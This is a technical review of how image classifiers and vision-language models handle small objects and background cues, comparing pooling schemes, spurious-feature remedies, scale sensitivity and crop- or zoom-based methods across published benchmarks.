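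For average pooling, the formula also shows what happens to a single object as the picture grows. The object raises the mean by about 1/P, while chance responses elsewhere vary by √(α(1 − α)/P). The ratio of the two is

1 / √(P · α(1 − α)),

which halves whenever the number of positions quadruples. With a false response at one position in 100, the object stands out by two standard deviations among 25 positions, by one among 100 and by half of one among 400.

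In their experiments, which predate deep networks for photographs, a compromise between average and max pooling worked best. They put the measured average m into the max-pooling formula, 1 − (1 − m)^P, and chose P freely. With P = 256, a feature present at one position in 1,024 gets a value of 0.22, and one present at ten positions gets 0.92, so a tenfold difference in area becomes a fourfold difference in value. On a set of 15 kinds of scene, accuracy was 69.8% with average pooling, 63.5% with max pooling and 72.6% with the compromise.

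Attention can give a small object more weight because the weights depend on what each position contains. If an object's three cells together receive half the total weight, they need only as much evidence per cell as the background to match its influence. *Iterative Patch Selection for High-Resolution Image Recognition* (Bergner, Lippert and Mahendran, 2022) cuts a large image into patches, describes each one separately with the same network, and combines only those with the highest attention weights. Training still uses only one label per image.

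They tested this on 1.3-megapixel road photographs in which the network had to read a speed limit sign, sometimes far away, or report that there was none. A ResNet-18 applied to the whole image was right 84.1% of the time, and 76.3% when the image was shrunk to about a third of its width. Patch selection reached 98.5% with two patches per image, compared with 28.3% for two patches chosen at random. Keeping all 192 patches and weighting them by attention gave 98.4%, so the gain over the ordinary network did not depend on discarding patches. The gain could come from the weighting, from processing each patch without its surroundings, or from both.

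In another test, Bergner and colleagues placed five digits on canvases of 1,000 to 10,000 pixels a side, and the network had to identify the digit that appeared three times. The ordinary network's accuracy fell steeply towards chance from 3,000 pixels on. Patch selection stayed accurate up to 8,000 pixels and declined only slightly after that, although just five of 40,000 patches were relevant at the largest size. The limits Pawlowski and colleagues found are therefore specific to particular networks and training sets.

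Results on tumor detection confirm this. On whole CAMELYON slides, which average 71,800 patches each, Bergner and colleagues' patch-selection network reached an AUC of 98.1% after training on 270 labelled slides. AUC is the chance that a slide with cancer ranks above one without. A system trained with detailed outlines of the tumors reached 99.4%, while ordinary convolutional networks on shrunken slides did worse than a trivial classifier. But the patch-selection network had first learned from the patches without any labels, so it had far more training material than 270 slides suggest.

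### Unlearned or outweighed

In the digit test, a network that never learns the object scores at chance. In photographs, the background can hide the same failure by giving clues to the label. Sports balls in COCO fill only 0.3–0.4% of the image on average, close to the limit for digits, and they tend to appear with playing fields and players. A network could label nearly all such pictures correctly without detecting a ball. Pawlowski and colleagues suggest a harder test, in which the pictures without a ball also contain people and baseball bats.

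In the other failure, the network has learned the object but the background outweighs it. Recognition recovers when the competing background is removed, as it did for Kirichenko and colleagues' Waterbirds network when the backgrounds were plain gray. Retraining the last layer can correct this error, whereas a network that never learned the object needs more examples, larger views of it or a different way of pooling. The gray test can fail to distinguish the two failures when the object is tiny, because dilution, blur or unfamiliar size may still prevent recognition.

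*Rethinking Multi-Label Image Classification With Deep Learning* (2026), a survey of methods for naming everything in a picture, still lists small objects as a major bottleneck. One remedy it discusses is to use large, easily recognized objects as clues to the small ones. That may raise accuracy on ordinary scenes, but the survey also describes how the presence of one object leads classifiers to name others that often appear with it but are absent from the image.

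### Tissue as a spurious cue

In medical images, the amount of visible tissue can become a spurious feature. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Patch-wise Tumor Classification on High-Resolution Multimodal Images* (Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler, 2025) studied microscope images several thousand pixels wide, cut into patches. A patch counted as "tumor" if at least one of its pixels showed tumor. Tumor patches tended to be full of tissue, while most of the others were nearly all black background, so a network could do well by measuring how much tissue each patch contained.

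A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned normally made relatively more mistakes on tumor patches with little tumor and on healthy patches with a lot of tissue. The first result could mean that small tumors are hard to see. The second is better evidence that the network used the amount of tissue as a sign of tumor, although patches with more healthy tissue also have more places that could resemble a tumor. The amount of tissue is also not a purely spurious feature here, because most of the tissue in the tumor patches was tumor. Adding healthy tissue around a tumor of fixed size would be a stricter test.

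For the remedy, Asaad and colleagues divided the patches into four groups by label and by whether tissue covered more or less than a chosen threshold. They used GERNE, a method they had developed earlier. Before each update it draws one batch of patches with the usual imbalance between groups and another that is more balanced, and computes the direction in which each would change the weights, g(b) and g(lb). The update follows

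g(lb) + β · (g(lb) − g(b)).

With β = 0, the method trains on the more balanced batch. A positive β pushes training further in the direction that distinguishes that batch from the biased one. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Chosen for best | Worst group, 10% threshold | Class average, 10% | Worst group, 3% threshold | Class average, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
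| Ordinary | Class average | 63.75 | 93.51 | 48.94 | 93.47 |
| Ordinary | Worst group | 73.54 | 92.30 | 69.46 | 92.94 |
| GERNE | Worst group | 80.93 | 90.90 | 76.40 | 88.63 |

Changing only the measure used to select the network's settings and final version raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 and 21 points, with almost no downside. When the same measure was used for both methods, GERNE scored about 7 points higher on that group than ordinary training. GERNE lowered average accuracy by 4.3 points at the 3% threshold, though Asaad and colleagues call its loss minor. A surgeon might still accept that loss, because patches with little tissue include the edges of tumors, where it is hardest to decide what to remove.

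### When size is part of the diagnosis

A classifier for ordinary photographs should give the same answer whether a dog is near or far. But in a microscope image with a known magnification, a nucleus that spans twice as many pixels is twice as wide, and its larger size can indicate disease. *On the Scale Invariance in State of the Art CNNs* (Graziani, Lompech and colleagues, 2021) argues that networks trained on ImageNet learn to disregard size, which can harm diagnosis when hospitals reuse them.

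To find where this happens, they averaged each layer's features over all positions in photographs of albatrosses, kites (the bird) and racing cars, and fitted a linear formula that predicts the object share from those averages. They scored the predictions on held-out photographs by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the mean, and negative for worse ones. The table shows the results for albatrosses in InceptionV3, an ImageNet network with eleven main blocks numbered from 0.

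| Part of the network | R² |
|---|---|
| Block 2 | −3.12 |
| Block 3 | 0.59 |
| Block 6 | 0.79 |
| Block 8 | 0.84 |
| Block 10 | 0.54 |
| Class scores | −0.12 |

Early blocks respond to patterns too small to reveal an object's size. Information about size peaks at block 8 but can no longer be read from the class scores. An untrained copy of the network never scored above 0.08, so the information in the middle blocks came from training. ResNet-50 showed a similar rise and fall. Graziani and colleagues acknowledge that a negative score does not prove the information is gone, because it might remain in a form that cannot be recovered with a linear formula.

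They then removed the blocks after the peak and trained the shortened networks to estimate the average area of cell nuclei in breast cancer images at magnifications from 5 to 40 times. The table gives the average error in pixels.

| Network | Pretrained, all blocks | Trained from scratch | Pretrained, late blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 81.85 | 82.30 | 54.93 |
| ResNet-50 | 70.08 | 95.66 | 54.76 |

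Shortening the networks reduced the error by 33% and 22% and improved their estimates of the magnification. Agreement with the true magnification, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.435 to 0.571 for InceptionV3 but only from 0.610 to 0.623 for ResNet-50.

It is less clear that the gain comes from restoring sensitivity to size. The full pretrained networks in this comparison already lacked their ImageNet class scores, the only outputs from which size could no longer be read, and InceptionV3's last block still scored 0.54. Late blocks are also the most specialized for ImageNet's categories, which might be why removing them helps with cell nuclei. A medical task in which size doesn't matter would have been a useful control.

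Average pooling probably helps these networks preserve information about object size. If a feature responds to nuclei, its average rises as they cover more of the image, whereas its maximum may hardly change. Max pooling, which makes a tiny tumor easier to detect, can therefore make the tumor's size harder to determine.

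## Cropping, zooming and separating the object from its context

Fine-tuning on objects of all sizes and adding noise to backgrounds, as core risk minimization does, both change the network. Cropping instead changes the image the network receives. Cropping closely around a small object enlarges it, raises its share of the image and removes much of the scenery, so it could help whether the errors come from the object's size, its share of the image or the scenery. An improvement after cropping therefore does not show which of these caused the errors.

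### The best of 324 crops

Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, measured how much accuracy a perfect choice of crop could recover. They resized each test image to 36 sizes, with the shorter side between 10 and 1,024 pixels. At each size they cropped nine 224 × 224-pixel squares, centered on the cells of a 3 × 3 grid. They counted an image as correctly classified if the network labelled at least one of its 324 crops correctly.

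The table compares this ideal choice with the usual single crop and with averaging the network's probabilities over many enlarged views, which could work in practice. Figures are percentages of ImageNet validation images.

| Network | Usual crop | Average over enlarged views | Best of 36 views | Best of 324 views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.16 | 56.98 | 85.19 | 90.03 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.75 | 77.30 | 94.46 | 96.78 |
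| ViT-B/32 | 75.75 | 79.31 | 95.05 | 97.19 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.03 | 74.45 | 94.19 | 96.78 |

Choosing the ideal crop raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 21 points, while averaging raised it by 1.6. Taking the most confident label from any of the enlarged views lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, so the network's confidence was a poor guide to the right crop.

The ideal choice does so much better because it uses the correct label to pick the view. Randomly guessing 324 different labels out of 1,000 would include the right one 32.4% of the time, and a network's guesses are far from random. Suppose a network can tell that a dog belongs to one of four breeds but picks among them at random in each view. It would be right 25% of the time with one view, but at least one of 20 independent views would be right 99.7% of the time. Real views overlap and so are not independent, which makes the effect smaller,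 but a correct label somewhere among 324 answers is still weak evidence that the network can recognize the object.

A correct label from an ideal view does not show that the network used the object. When Taesiri and colleagues masked the objects' bounding boxes, an ideal choice of view still gave a correct label for 45.23% of the images. They suggest that progress since AlexNet may have come largely from learning where to zoom, because AlexNet's features suffice for 90% of ImageNet if someone supplies the right view. But choosing that view is much of the task of recognition, and the experiment used the correct labels to choose it.

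They also tested MEMO, a more elaborate method that doesn't need the label. It briefly retrains the network on each test image so that the network's average prediction over 16 altered copies of the image becomes more confident. MEMO raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 76.13% to 77.27% with its usual alterations, and to 77.50% with random crops.

### Centered test sets and images that stay hard

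Zooming helped much more on two test sets meant to be difficult. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that classifiers mislabel, and ObjectNet shows everyday objects from unusual angles and in varied settings. Enlarging each ImageNet-A picture and keeping only its center raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. Some increase was likely with any new framing, because a score so close to zero has little room to fall. Views centered elsewhere also changed the framing, but for ResNet-50 the worst of these positions scored about 25 points lower than the center on ImageNet-A and 23 points lower on ObjectNet. On the other test sets the gap was only one to five points. A method that zooms towards the middle can therefore score well on these two sets without being any better at finding objects.

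CLIP was an exception, losing accuracy whether the central view was enlarged or reduced. Taesiri and colleagues suggest that CLIP may need some background to recognize an object, or that it may already focus on the relevant part of the picture. They did not test which is right.

To find images that zooming does not help classify, they collected those that CLIP mislabelled in all 324 views and removed many with doubtful labels. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Hard (unrelated to Moayeri and colleagues' Hard ImageNet), has 10,980 images. ResNet-50 labels 14.74% of them correctly. The best network tested, an EfficientNet that takes 800-pixel images, reached 39.00%, against 88.40% on ordinary ImageNet. About 14.7% of the dataset's labels are probably still wrong. Many of the remaining failures involve drawings, odd poses or confusion between similar classes, so an object can be hard to classify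 even when it is well framed.

### Classifying the object and the whole picture separately

A practical system has to find the object without being told the label, and it should not discard the context when the object alone is unclear. Janouskova and colleagues built one called RCOR, which works in three steps:

1. A detector called OWLv2 draws boxes around anything that looks like an object. Each box k gets an "objectness" score w(k), which does not depend on any class name.
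2. A classifier labels the crop inside each box, with confidence p(k), and separately labels the whole picture, with confidence p(full).
3. The system selects the crop with the highest w(k) · p(k). It accepts that crop's label if w(k) · p(k) > w(1) · p(full), where w(1) is the highest objectness score in the picture, and otherwise keeps the label for the whole picture.

If there is only one box, the objectness scores cancel, and the system picks the more confident of the two answers instead of adding up the evidence from object and context.

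The table gives accuracy in percent for ConvNeXt V2-Tiny, a convolutional network, and SigLIP2, a model trained on images and captions. "Whole" means the full photograph, without the usual central crop. The two animal columns come from CounterAnimal, a dataset that groups photographs of each species by whether the background is common or rare.

| Network and input | ImageNet | Hard ImageNet | Animals, common | Animals, rare | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
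|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, whole | 82.35 | 81.33 | 87.26 | 71.62 | 10.36 | 25.70 |
| ConvNeXt, object crop | 82.23 | 76.40 | 89.15 | 77.64 | 29.99 | 39.25 |
| ConvNeXt, combined | 83.38 | 81.33 | 89.96 | 77.69 | 25.64 | 37.86 |
| ConvNeXt, central crop | 82.89 | 81.33 | 89.69 | 76.68 | 13.77 | 37.53 |
| SigLIP2, whole | 82.12 | 74.40 | 91.95 | 82.42 | 60.93 | 60.68 |
| SigLIP2, object crop | 77.15 | 57.33 | 90.96 | 83.02 | 64.63 | 59.44 |
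| SigLIP2, combined | 82.41 | 73.07 | 92.58 | 84.31 | 65.87 | 64.00 |

On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the combined system did slightly better than the whole picture alone, though Janouskova and colleagues note that part of this gain may come just from having two predictions. The gains were larger where the backgrounds were unusual. However, a central crop, which uses no detector, accounted for 11.8 of the 12.2 points ConvNeXt gained on ObjectNet and 5.1 of the 6.1 it gained on animals with rare backgrounds. Finding the object accounted for most of the gain only on ImageNet-A.

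The animal results are also an imperfect test of backgrounds. Agarwal and colleagues point out that CounterAnimal's photographs were divided according to CLIP's accuracy, so the "rare" group may also be harder for reasons other than background.

Spawrious is a cleaner test. It is a set of generated dog pictures in which each breed's background changes between training and testing. A ResNet-50 scored 80.90% on whole pictures and 96.38% when it was trained and tested on crops. Combining crops with whole pictures gave 91.91%, so restoring the context also restored some of the errors it had caused. Context was useful for photographs of fungi, where cropping lowered ConvNeXt's accuracy from 47.57% to 44.96% and the combination raised it to 48.17%. Many fungi grow only in certain habitats, which the background can reveal.

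### When the detector finds the wrong thing

Hard ImageNet, where small objects and strong cues coincide, is the only dataset on which RCOR did not help. Cropping lowered ConvNeXt's accuracy by 5 points and SigLIP2's by 17, and combining the answers brought neither above its accuracy on whole pictures. To test whether the detector caused this, Janouskova and colleagues prompted OWLv2 with the correct label to produce new boxes. They also fine-tuned a copy of ConvNeXt on crops from ImageNet's training photographs. The whole-picture accuracy for comparison is 81.33%.

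| Boxes on Hard ImageNet | Crop, ordinary network | Crop, fine-tuned network | Combined, ordinary | Combined, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn without the label | 76.40 | 72.27 | 81.33 | 79.20 |
| Drawn with the label | 66.27 | 80.93 | 82.13 | 85.47 |

The ordinary network did 10 points worse on crops made with the better boxes, probably because a box drawn without the label often surrounds something larger, such as the gymnast instead of the balance beam, and the network gets the right answer from the context inside the box. A box around the beam itself excludes that context. The fine-tuned network improved by almost 9 points with the better boxes, so a network trained on close crops can recognize most of these objects from them.

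The 85.47% is an upper limit, because the correct label helps the system choose which object to name as well as locate it. In a photograph of dogs pulling a sled, for example, it settles whether the answer is the dogs or the sled. Better detection may not be enough for every classifier. A much larger network, EVA-02, scored 90.00% on whole Hard ImageNet pictures, 87.33% with RCOR and 89.07% with RCOR and label-drawn boxes. Janouskova and colleagues attribute the drop to the detector, but even with label-drawn boxes the score was slightly lower than on whole pictures. They had not fine-tuned EVA-02 on crops.

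### Can a system find an object before recognizing it?

Cropping seems circular, because the system needs the crop to recognize the snorkel but may have to recognize the snorkel to know where to crop. In an earlier method, Guided Cropping, Saranrittichai and colleagues had CLIP make a few initial guesses, prompted a detector with those class names, and classified the resulting crop. This can fail if the initial guesses leave out "snorkel", because the detector is then not prompted to find one.

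RCOR avoids this by checking only whether something is an object. With the same version of CLIP, RCOR raised accuracy by 2.5 points on ImageNet and 9.6 on ImageNet-A, compared with 1.1 and 2.6 for Guided Cropping, though the two methods were tested with different text prompts. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) takes a similar approach, using a program to outline every object in the picture and an image encoder to process each one separately.

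These methods can draw boxes without being given an object's name, but they still need a way to choose among the boxes. Weighting each label's confidence by its box's objectness score favours prominent objects. If a gymnast has an objectness score of 0.6 and the beam 0.25, a 50% confident label for the gymnast outranks a 90% confident label for the beam. Dropping the objectness weights raised ConvNeXt's crop accuracy on Hard ImageNet from 76.40% to 77.87%, but lowered its combined accuracy from 81.33% to 79.07%, because the weights also filter out bad boxes. Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for named objects, often gave high confidence to objects that were absent, and CutLER, which outlines objects without names, did much worse than OWLv2.

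This circularity is weaker when a user asks about a particular object, because the question specifies the target. But a system can still miss the object because it is small. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, asked three multimodal models to mark the region relevant to a question in pictures reduced to about a seventeenth of their original pixels. The models' boxes covered the target for only 19–62% of the questions.

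### Small details in multimodal models

Multimodal models still miss small details. *Towards Perceiving Small Visual Details in Zero-shot Visual Question Answering* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2023) found that accuracy fell by up to 46% as the subject of a question got smaller, and that cropping by hand recovered much of the loss. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) tested much newer models on 601 multiple-choice questions about small objects in large photographs. They sent each photograph whole, as an overview with up to nine overlapping tiles, or through a two-step zoom, in which the model first named the region it needed and then received a crop of it along with the overview. The table gives accuracy in percent.

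| Model | Whole photograph | Up to nine tiles | Two-step zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59.2 | 73.7 | 73.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4 | 83.5 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 58.6 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.1 | 80.5 | 83.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 38.6 | 65.7 | 70.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.7 | 83.7 | 82.2 |

OpenAI's service rejected 215 of the whole photographs as too large, so the two GPT figures for whole photographs are a poor measure of vision. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 79.0% on the rest. The other services shrink large photographs before the model receives them, so tiles restore lost detail. But tiles also raised accuracy on photographs that Claude's service had not shrunk, by 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet. Lost detail cannot explain that part of the gain, and Vohra and Xu think it comes from the object filling more of each image.

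Researchers disagree about why zooming in helps. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *HiDe* that background distraction is the main problem. In their tests, enlarging whole pictures did not consistently improve two models' accuracy, but Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose steadily as more of the background was masked at a fixed resolution. Their method, which extracts the relevant regions and packs them into a compact picture, raised InternVL3-8B's accuracy on V\*Bench, a test of small details, from 80.6% to 91.6%. But masking the background also shows the model where to look, so the improvement may not come only from removing distractions.

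Ge and colleagues separated these effects on questions that a model first got wrong and then got right after a zoom. They gave three open models the location of the target and changed one thing at a time. As a control, they repeated each change on a random region of the same size. On two benchmarks, when the model's first view was a reduced copy of the picture, the changes corrected these shares of the errors:

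| What the model received | Errors corrected | Same change, random region |
|---|---|---|
| Picture with the background masked | 23–38% | 9–15% |
| Picture plus a crop at the size already seen | 20–27% | 2–4% |
| Picture plus the same crop, enlarged | 65–74% | 1–2% |

The enlarged crop spread the same pixels over more tokens without adding detail, so an object's size on the model's grid matters even when no detail is lost. When the first view was close to full resolution, removing the background corrected most of the errors on V\*Bench, which fits the result of Liu and colleagues. The two accounts seem to apply at different resolutions. The experiment covers only errors that zooming could fix, in models far smaller than the leading ones.

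Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 and Gemini 4. They describe an object's size by the number of tokens it spans on each side:

S = m · s / t,

where m is the object's side in original pixels, s is the factor by which the image is resized, and t is the side of a token. On an architectural drawing 11,236 pixels wide, a 74-pixel symbol shrinks to about 13 pixels and spans 0.4 of a 32-pixel token. Where S was below 1.5, splitting images without shrinking them further raised the share of objects found by 0.10 to 0.46 on average.

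They also kept S fixed and changed only how much each request contained. When they packed eight tiles of a drawing into one request, the share of symbols that GPT-5.6 found fell from 0.77 to 0.47. The symbols had the same size and detail as before, so the extra material to search must have caused the loss. At S = 1.5, the newer GPT-6.1 found about 90% of the targets in test images with more than 300 of them, while GPT-5.6 reached that rate only in images with up to about 130.

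### Answers that come from the surroundings

Inferring an object from its scene is a different problem from missing a small object, and the evidence for it comes mostly from older or smaller models. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a multimodal model on pictures that kept an object's usual setting but not the object. The model wrongly detected the absent object in 56–65% of cases. Further training designed to break the association reduced this to 12–23%. In *SpurLens*, LLaVA 1.6 was 36.0 points better at detecting a ping-pong ball when a racket was present, and Llama 3.2 was 25.3 points better. The largest gap for GPT-4o-mini was 8.0 points, with the floor as the cue.

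The effect of context varies between vision-language models. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) found that a version of LLaVA recognized 71% of objects with the background masked and 62% in the full scene, whereas the background helped InternVL.

Vohra and Xu provide only indirect evidence about current commercial models. They looked at questions that a model answered correctly with tiles but not with the whole photograph. Given the whole photograph, the two Gemini models chose a wrong answer with high confidence in 43–48% of these cases, and the two Claude models did so in 5–9%. Both Claude and Gemini responded that they could not tell in about half of the cases. The confident errors may be guesses based on the scene, but Vohra and Xu did not test the same photographs with the objects removed, which would show whether the scene alone produces those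 answers.
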